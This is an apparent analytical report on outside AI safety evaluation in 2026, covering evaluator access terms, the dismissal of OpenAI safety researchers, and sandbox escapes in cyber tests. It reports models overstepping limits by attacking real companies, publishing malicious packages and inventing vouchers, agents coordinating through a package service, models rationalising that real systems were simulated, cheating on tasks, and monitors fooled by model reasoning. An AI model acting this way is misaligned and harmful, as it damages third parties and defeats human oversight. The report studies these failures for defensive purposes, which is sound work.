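Evaluators need to talk to staff because documents rarely describe what all the staff already know. Employees "help you find your blind spots", said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. METR (2025) drew on interviews with key employees as well as written answers when it reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage risk report.

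Anthropic now encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Apollo's staff at OpenAI work under stricter rules. They can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

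Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. This is a reasonable precaution, because an offhand remark can be wrong. But it gives OpenAI a veto over anything for which testimony is the only evidence, and asking OpenAI to confirm a remark may reveal who made it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, though readers still wouldn't know what was left out.

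### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees had a recent reason to be careful about such conversations. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on.

OpenAI and the researchers give different reasons for the firings. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian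 Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired all broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes a statement that refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published".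 OpenAI denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders cannot settle this from the public record. OpenAI has not disclosed what information it says the three mishandled, and they deny wrongdoing but cannot show what its investigation found. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz acknowledges that OpenAI may have legal reasons to stay silent, but he also notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

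The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over his contact with METR, but not which message OpenAI objected to, has good reason to say as little as possible. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They also asked it to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

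Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but METR was among the four evaluators announced in November. The terms Apollo published answer part of the request for clear rules, because employees on the approved list now know they may talk. The terms probably make other employees more cautious, because an engineer who is not on the list and notices something alarming has to accept that OpenAI will learn of the approach to Apollo before Apollo's staff can discuss the concern properly.

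### Redaction and publication

Developers have legitimate secrets, and some details in a safety report could help an attacker. But information a company considers valuable often also reveals how dangerous a model is. A broad right to redact therefore lets the company remove evidence for an unwelcome finding, even if it leaves the finding itself in the report.

Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's findings and may redact only narrow categories of information. According to UA.News, these include customer data, material protected by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. Excluding architecture may prove important, because a model's design affects whether people can read its reasoning. METR may explain the nature of a redaction and say publicly whether it was justified, without revealing the redacted content.

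OpenAI has agreed to something similar with Apollo. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the July pilot, in which METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. This departed from what OpenAI described to Reuters earlier in October as its standard practice, which is that evaluators can say whether it has made major redactions.

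The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. Outsiders know least about internal deployment, and the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released. Transluce could find a serious problem in an internal model and still publish an accurate, reassuring report on the released ones. Someone outside the company's management will see the full version, because it goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company.

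Some evaluators, such as SecureBio at Anthropic, have no right to publish without the developer's consent. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind that AI companies already use with some evaluators. It can bar them from publishing confidential information unless the company agrees. Anthropic defends its approval right as a temporary measure while a new evaluator learns how its models work. That would be easier to accept if there were a deadline for moving the evaluator to a higher tier.

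Readers can spot a bad redaction only if the evaluator is allowed to describe it. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions by stated criteria, including their scope and whether Anthropic's public reasons for them were sound. A developer can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of the document. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research had no redactions, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal test suites, and METR did not review whether omitting it was appropriate.

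### Settling disputes

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can also raise concerns directly with the committee. This process gives OpenAI a chance to resolve disputes quietly, but Transluce may lose time, and even a one-week dispute would take up a sixth of a six-week pilot.

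This procedure helps only if the committee is willing and able to overrule the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees early signs that OpenAI's nonprofit is not overseeing the company as closely as its restructuring agreements intended, and suspects that the nonprofit lacks the staff and access it needs for that oversight. The group acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

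METR has a different remedy at Anthropic, because it can make a dispute over redactions public. This possibility gives Anthropic an incentive to be reasonable beforehand. The remedy works less well for disputes about access, since METR may not know what Anthropic has not shown it.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

Under the terms announced in November, OpenAI has not provided the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

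Von Arx told NPR that the evaluators have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Those two are restricted to approved contacts unless OpenAI agrees to more. She also said that none of the evaluators has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. This may be the most important gap, because evaluators could use the messages to find out whom to interview and which documents to request.

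After his dismissal, Korbak called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Zvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention the September pledge and presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which is much vaguer about outside evaluation. He was still glad that the assessments were happening, since OpenAI had accepted them voluntarily and chosen credible partners.

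OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said evaluators were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of the access on offer, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each evaluator receives what its task needs.

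That list goes well beyond what most evaluators had a year earlier. But OpenAI's evaluators generally can't follow an unexpected lead into another team's work without asking, as an employee can. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, which would be a fairer test of the pledge. They have not settled the details. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) carries a notice of an October post in which Apollo said that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to check for scheming. A four-month pilot with approved contacts does not provide that.

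### Measuring one agreement against the evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators have tried to agree on terms among themselves so that developers can't use competition between them to get weaker terms. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions evaluators should work under. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in its final report. Although documenting the conditions doesn't remove bad terms, it should make reports easier to compare, because a reader could see, for example, that one evaluator had raw transcripts and another had only summaries.

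More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter in which evaluators ask, as minimum conditions, for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR added more specific proposals, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR also wanted access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

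Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in more detail than most, so its pilot is a useful one to check against METR's proposals.

- On code and infrastructure, the pilot falls well short. Transluce gets a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents. It can run some of its own tests on those models, but OpenAI decides whether it sees anything more.
- Transluce's published terms do not promise private interviews. According to Mother Jones, it can speak only to researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance.
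- Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can request redactions. The published terms set no deadline for that review, so timely publication depends on OpenAI's cooperation.
- On limits to access, the pilot does well. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.
- Transluce can say publicly if redactions had a meaningful effect on its conclusions. This largely satisfies METR's condition, except that results about internal models stay out of the report entirely.

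So the agreement is strongest on disclosing its own limits and weakest on the access needed to investigate freely. It is useful that careful readers can tell how little Transluce saw, but they will learn less about OpenAI because it saw so little. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer on access and on conversations with staff. The published terms of Transluce's pilot also don't mention the protection from retaliation that the public letter asks for. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an evaluator might reasonably want that protection for both its own staff and the employees who talk to it.

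## Running tests in isolation and interpreting the results

Evaluators usually test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by telling it to attempt one. The common format is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they hide secret text on a machine and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Developers often switch off the filters that would block such an attempt in the public product, so that the test measures what the underlying model can do. The sandbox then has to keep the model away from every target except those the evaluators built.

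### Realism and containment

A sandbox separates the model from the evaluators' own systems and from the internet. Nobody argues for opening the first boundary. Whether to allow internet access is a harder decision, because human attackers use the internet constantly, and a model tested without it may look weaker than it would be in an attacker's hands. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post by Irregular, a startup that runs such tests for the largest developers, makes this case for a controlled connection in some attack scenarios. UK AISI gave the models it tested internet access for the same reason.

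An internet connection can also spoil a test, because the model may look up the answers. In 2026, the institutes of nine countries and the European Union agreed on guidance for outside evaluators. That guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, recommends disabling internet access wherever it is not essential. Isolation therefore makes tests of self-contained puzzles both safer and more accurate. The argument for allowing a connection applies mainly to tests of a whole attack campaign.

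As a compromise, evaluators can allow connections only to listed addresses or copy the websites the model needs into the sandbox. UK AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but not in its cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it tests hacking, where they were most needed. It is now adding them there, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time. Irregular has cut off internet access entirely until it has a new process for containing models, according to an anonymous source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

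### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests with Irregular. Anthropic's account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), is the fullest. Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. On 23 July it found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and it stopped its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It told Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

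In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did so in four runs and reached a database of real customer or business records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and fifteen outside systems ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The fourth was the January break-in that Anthropic's first search had missed.

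Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, which did not match the actual test setup. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says both companies could have done more to catch it, by checking the connections beforehand, watching the logs live or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic is planning its fixes as if it alone were responsible.

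OpenAI disclosed its case on 4 August. A model had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target, according to the statement quoted in Willison (2026). Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness at an unnamed company. The Information reported that the model also altered the company's internal environment, but according to the trade site ComplexDiscovery, Meta has neither confirmed this nor released a full incident report.

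Google disclosed its incident much later. One of its Gemini models got into the systems of three companies in May, and Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google disclosed nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked in September, according to *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026), which relays the Journal's report. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs without a disclosed security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Anyone who compared the companies' public records that August would have wrongly concluded that Google had had no lapse.

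Google said the break-ins did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm, and compared them to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bug bounty has agreed to be probed. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google also told the Journal it did not consider the break-ins misalignment, since the model stopped each time it realised it was inside a real service. Google says the three companies have been notified.

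Irregular's own account, published in August, left much unexplained. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* points out that it gave no total number of incidents. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic writes that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular also said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google, which Irregular had told at the end of July about the May break-ins, had not yet commented.

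Unlike in these cases, UK AISI had connected its models to the internet on purpose. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all between 25 and 28 July. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code, which a human maintainer rejected.

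UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended every run within an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attacks failed only because people were vigilant. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the disabled filters (Willison, 2026). UK AISI largely agrees, saying that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It intends to have METR review the incident.

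| | Anthropic | Google | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the tests ran | January 2026, and from April | May 2026 | 25–28 July 2026 |
| Why the model had internet access | A misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed | Irregular left it open by mistake | UK AISI allowed it on purpose |
| How the organisation found out | It searched old transcripts | Irregular told it | Its security monitoring raised an alert |
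| Time from finding out to public disclosure | Six days for the first three incidents | About seven weeks | One week |

### What to agree before the first run

When a developer and an evaluator share a test environment, they need a written description of its network that both have approved. Someone should check the description from inside the environment before each run, because in Irregular's tests it did not match the network. Invented company names also need checking before each run. Irregular now plans to recheck them continuously, since a real company can register a matching domain after the test's designers have chosen a name. A simpler precaution is to use a domain ending that internet standards reserve, such as ".test", because no real company can own a domain with that ending, though a model may take it as a sign that the scenario is artificial.

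The instructions should also state which systems the model may attack. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did. In July Anthropic thought that a clear statement would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but its later experiments make this look optimistic. Anthropic (2026) recreated the incidents, including in tasks that the model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was the most willing of the tested models to act against outsiders or leave its sandbox, and in one recreation it was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Clear instructions are worth having, but the network controls have to work even if the model ignores them.

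Evaluators should confirm that the task has a legitimate solution. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task's intended scope. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep their limits, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Evaluators should also give the model a way to abort the task. In the January incident, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

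#### Live monitoring

UK AISI's agents were active for up to three days before an alert came from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the evaluation. At Anthropic, the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Irregular explains that these tests are difficult to monitor because the model is supposed to behave like an attacker, so ordinary security tools flag almost everything it does, and because the incidents happened late in long runs. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec was unimpressed and told The Record that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

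Part of the answer is probably to monitor where the model connects as well as how it behaves. An attack on an approved target is part of the test, but a connection to an unapproved address is a reason to stop, whatever the model is doing there. Software can check an address much more easily than it can judge behavior.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents, and those that block actions live reliably did. But a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that its environment was simulated.

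#### Who may stop a run

UK AISI owned the machines and ran the tests, so it could stop everything within an hour. When a contractor is involved, each organisation might wait for the other to act. They should agree that either can stop a run alone, and each should name someone who is available at night, because the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The contractor has a reason to hesitate, because a false alarm could use up much of the time it has to deliver results, which for Irregular is typically 48 to 72 hours.

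The agreement should also cover how quickly the two tell each other about a problem. Anthropic identified the three incidents on Friday 24 July and says it notified Irregular the following Monday. Irregular's other customers were using environments with the same flaw, so a developer that finds such a problem should tell the contractor within hours. The contractor should be free to warn its other customers without naming the developer that reported it.

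#### Who is liable

A contract can settle which of the two pays if a test damages someone else's systems, who notifies the victims, and who keeps the logs, but it can't remove the victims' own claims, because they never agreed to it. The Record reports that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. When it published in August, neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had informed regulators or whether any affected organisation was considering legal action. Anthropic's decision to plan fixes as though it alone were responsible is sensible engineering, but it doesn't establish who would pay for any damage.

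Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Developers are well placed to enforce such requirements because they control access to the models, but the requirements should concern containment and leave the choice of tests to the evaluator.

### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a failure

A model fails a safety test if it does something dangerous. Once evaluators have ruled out a bug in the test, one failure shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is elsewhere. UK AISI stresses that its agents acted with the developers' filters off and an open connection, a configuration that customers cannot buy.

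A pass has more possible explanations than a failure. The evaluators may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have been sandbagging. The model may also have misbehaved without anyone noticing, as happened for months at Anthropic, or the behaviour may be too rare to appear in the number of runs the evaluators did. How much a reported pass shows depends on how well the evaluators ruled out these explanations.

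#### Elicitation

Elicitation means bringing out a model's abilities by improving the instructions, giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer. It can change a result a great deal, as can the number of attempts. Suppose a model completes an attack in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who gives it one attempt will most likely record a failure, but over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Since real attackers can usually try again, the number of attempts in a test should reflect how many an attacker could make.

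Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If evaluators adjust their prompts until the model does well on a set of questions, and then report its score on those same questions, part of that score comes from the adjustments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests dividing the questions into three sets. With 100 questions, evaluators might use three for first experiments, 72 for improving the prompts and 25, unseen until then, for the reported score. Evaluators should also record which settings they tried and discarded, how long the model could reason and whether its safeguards were on.

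This guidance does not cover the kind of test that went wrong in 2026. It leaves out tests of agents and of a model's tendencies, and it does not explain how to interpret results. The network's members say in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that they will address agents next.

#### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Evaluators look for signs of this recognition in the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes remarks that the situation seems artificial. The network recommends reporting such remarks alongside the results, but warns that their absence doesn't prove the model was unaware. How to measure awareness that a model does not express is an open research question.

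The 2026 incidents showed the reverse problem, with models often treating the real internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely took this at face value, writing that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. It judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In its later assessment, it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

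Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points during the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed outputs from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the attack. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing with its task.

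When a model says something like "this is only a simulation", it may be sincerely mistaken, or it may have reached a convenient conclusion that lets it continue. Evaluators can't tell which just by reading the transcript. Rerunning the model with altered evidence is a better test, but it requires access to the model and the full transcript, which many outside evaluators don't get.

The same method undermined a more encouraging finding. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped once it realised that its target was real. When researchers reran that model from points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also tested two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which took part in the harmful behaviours in roughly 30% of cases, well below Mythos 5's rate. They did so only after stating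 that the environment was simulated. This was true in the recreations, so it is hard to know what the models would do on the real internet.

### Working out what the numbers support

#### A hundred clean runs

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 100 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If staff start the model a thousand times a day under similar conditions, that rate would produce about 30 incidents a day.

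Ruling out rare behaviour takes many runs. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. An evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, and a test of 100 runs would miss behaviour that rare 99% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluators notice every failure. If their monitoring catches only half, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*, or 6% after 100 apparently clean runs. The runs also need to be independent, and a hundred runs of the same scenario reveal little about how the model behaves in a different one.

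Google's defence of Gemini rests on only three break-ins. The model stopped by itself in each, and a Google spokesperson said that it had "acted appropriately". Three cases are too few for the approximation 3/*n*, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%, on the rate at which the model would carry on. This record is therefore compatible with a model that would carry on more often than it stopped. Anthropic's experience with its research model is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

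#### Ten runs out of 122

UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were alike and independent, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) would be roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. But the runs involved seven models, and nearly all the unsanctioned actions came from one of them.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
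| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | Up to about 7% |

The overall figure of 8.2% describes none of these models well. It is too low for Mythos 5 and above the upper bound for the other five. A different mix of models would also have changed the figure, even if each model had behaved the same way.

Even the interval for Mythos 5 is probably too narrow. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so their actions were not independent. UK AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent. Some runs also had the faulty prompt. The data support the conclusion that Mythos 5 could do this and did so repeatedly under these conditions, but they don't give a reliable rate for other conditions, and UK AISI doesn't claim one.

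The choice of denominator matters as much as the interval, because a rate is useful only if readers know how many of the runs gave the model an opportunity to misbehave. Mythos 5 was involved in both Irregular's and UK AISI's incidents, but Irregular reported a rate of "fewer than 1 in 10,000" and UK AISI reported 8.2%. Irregular divided by a large number of simulations and did not say in how many of them the model had both an open connection and a reason to look outside. UK AISI divided by 122 runs, all with internet access.

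#### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

The lowest figure counts cheating runs as failures and the highest counts them as successes, while leaving them out gives a result in between. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, partly because of how METR calculates a horizon. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Each doubling of task length is an equal step on that scale, so a modest shift in the curve multiplies the result, and a 24-fold difference is about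 four and a half steps. When a model succeeds at most of even the longest tasks, the crossing point also depends heavily on a few failures, so rescoring a handful of runs can change it substantially.

Which figure to use depends on the question. An employer who wants to know how long a task the model can finish properly should use the lowest, 11.3 hours, because a faked result is useless to them. That figure is probably too low for someone worried about what the model could do if it tried to solve every task honestly, because a model that takes a shortcut may also have been able to do the work. The highest figure includes abilities that the model never demonstrated. Leaving out the cheating runs gives a fair estimate only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, and a model may well cheat more often on tasks it can't solve. Anyone who quotes only one of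 the three figures should at least state how METR scored the cheating.

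## Detecting, investigating and disclosing incidents

When a model breaks out of a test, someone at the company has to notice and stop it. Staff then have to judge how serious the event was, warn anyone affected, preserve the records and work out the cause. After that, the company decides what to tell the public and checks whether its fix works. The Hugging Face attack is the best case for studying this process, because the victim, the developer and outside investigators have all published accounts of it.

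### The Hugging Face attack, day by day

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service. They reached the internet through flaws in that service, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used them to get into Hugging Face's systems. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The chronology below follows OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

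| Date (2026) | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs use the package service to reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices some of this | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the package service, and take it offline | 6 before |
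| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 3 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 0 to 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker | 5 after |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
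| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood publish theirs | 46 after |

OpenAI identified its own agents as responsible nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. It told the public a day later, so nearly all of the delay came from not knowing that its agents were involved. The quick disclosure is only weak evidence of openness, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and had found OpenAI's hostname in its own investigation. Identification took 23 days from 27 June, when OpenAI's staff first received an alert about this kind of behaviour.

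The accounts differ slightly on how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, states that the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In OpenAI's version, its own alert on 19 July led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already done so in response to the attack, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. By this account, OpenAI discovered the misbehaviour itself but needed the victim's help to learn what its agents had done.

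### Detecting and containing

On 27 June, responders worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, responders found a much more serious problem, fixed the flaw behind it and let the tests restart two days later. The agents found a different flaw within about a day. OpenAI had fixed the first flaw without addressing why the agents kept looking for a way out. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents.

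The alarms worked at least some of the time, but staff responded to them with poor judgement. OpenAI's most useful fix is therefore probably to make pausing the default. It now monitors models' reasoning in more kinds of work and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That rule would have stopped the run on 27 June, because the alert was real and the responders knew it.

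OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but it is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and the page would have helped only if the person who received it had acted.

Containment took longer than the table suggests. On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut off most of the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the family that staff had missed. A company can't reliably stop a model without a complete list of where it is running. An auditor would need the same list to check a claim that the company monitors "all" internal use. OpenAI is now building tools to halt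 tests across the company.

### Near misses and the staff who report them

On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not download the files it needed, and it tried to break out through the package service but failed. This near miss was easy to ignore on its own. Four days later, an agent in a different training run left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. By the end of the month, agents had reached the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed these signals or failed to act on them.

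A log of near misses would have listed these events together, making it fairly obvious that in each case the agent had a task it could not complete by permitted means. The same was true of many agents in July, because a large share of ExploitGym's exercises turned out to be impossible. OpenAI could have looked for broken tasks in June, before anyone outside the company had suffered an intrusion of this kind.

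Developers run enormous numbers of tasks, and agents constantly try odd things. If a company escalated every failed attempt, its responders would soon ignore escalations. It is more sensible to make attempts easy to record and reserve lengthy investigations for patterns, such as the same behaviour in unrelated training runs or a repeat after a fix.

Automated monitors can do much of the recording. AI News reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents caught every case that employees had reported, and others that they would have missed. It puts the share of agent activity outside the monitor's coverage at less than 0.1%. But according to OpenAI's August report, such monitoring had concentrated on coding and much less on research workloads, where the Hugging Face attack started. The 0.1% figure was therefore evidently not a share of all the agent activity that needed monitoring.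 Where there is no monitor, the company depends on someone noticing a problem and deciding to report it.

That person may have to admit their own mistake or delay a colleague's experiment. A framework OpenAI published in September lets any employee flag misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. California alleges that OpenAI has discouraged staff from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers a few weeks after publishing the framework.

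Employees' right to flag a case is much more useful if the company also settles some awkward details in writing. Employees need to know whom they can turn to if the reviewers decide not to pursue a case, and whether they may describe it to an outside evaluator. They also need a promise that an honest mistake won't count against them if they report it promptly. The promise should not cover people who hide what they did, or employees won't take it seriously.

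### Classifying an incident and deciding whether to publish it

Responders have to classify an event before they know much about it, and the label often determines who hears about it. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety incident and security incident. In early July, its responders treated the takeover of the package service as a security problem. They fixed the flaw and reported it to the software's maker, but nobody treated the agents' cooperation as a separate problem.

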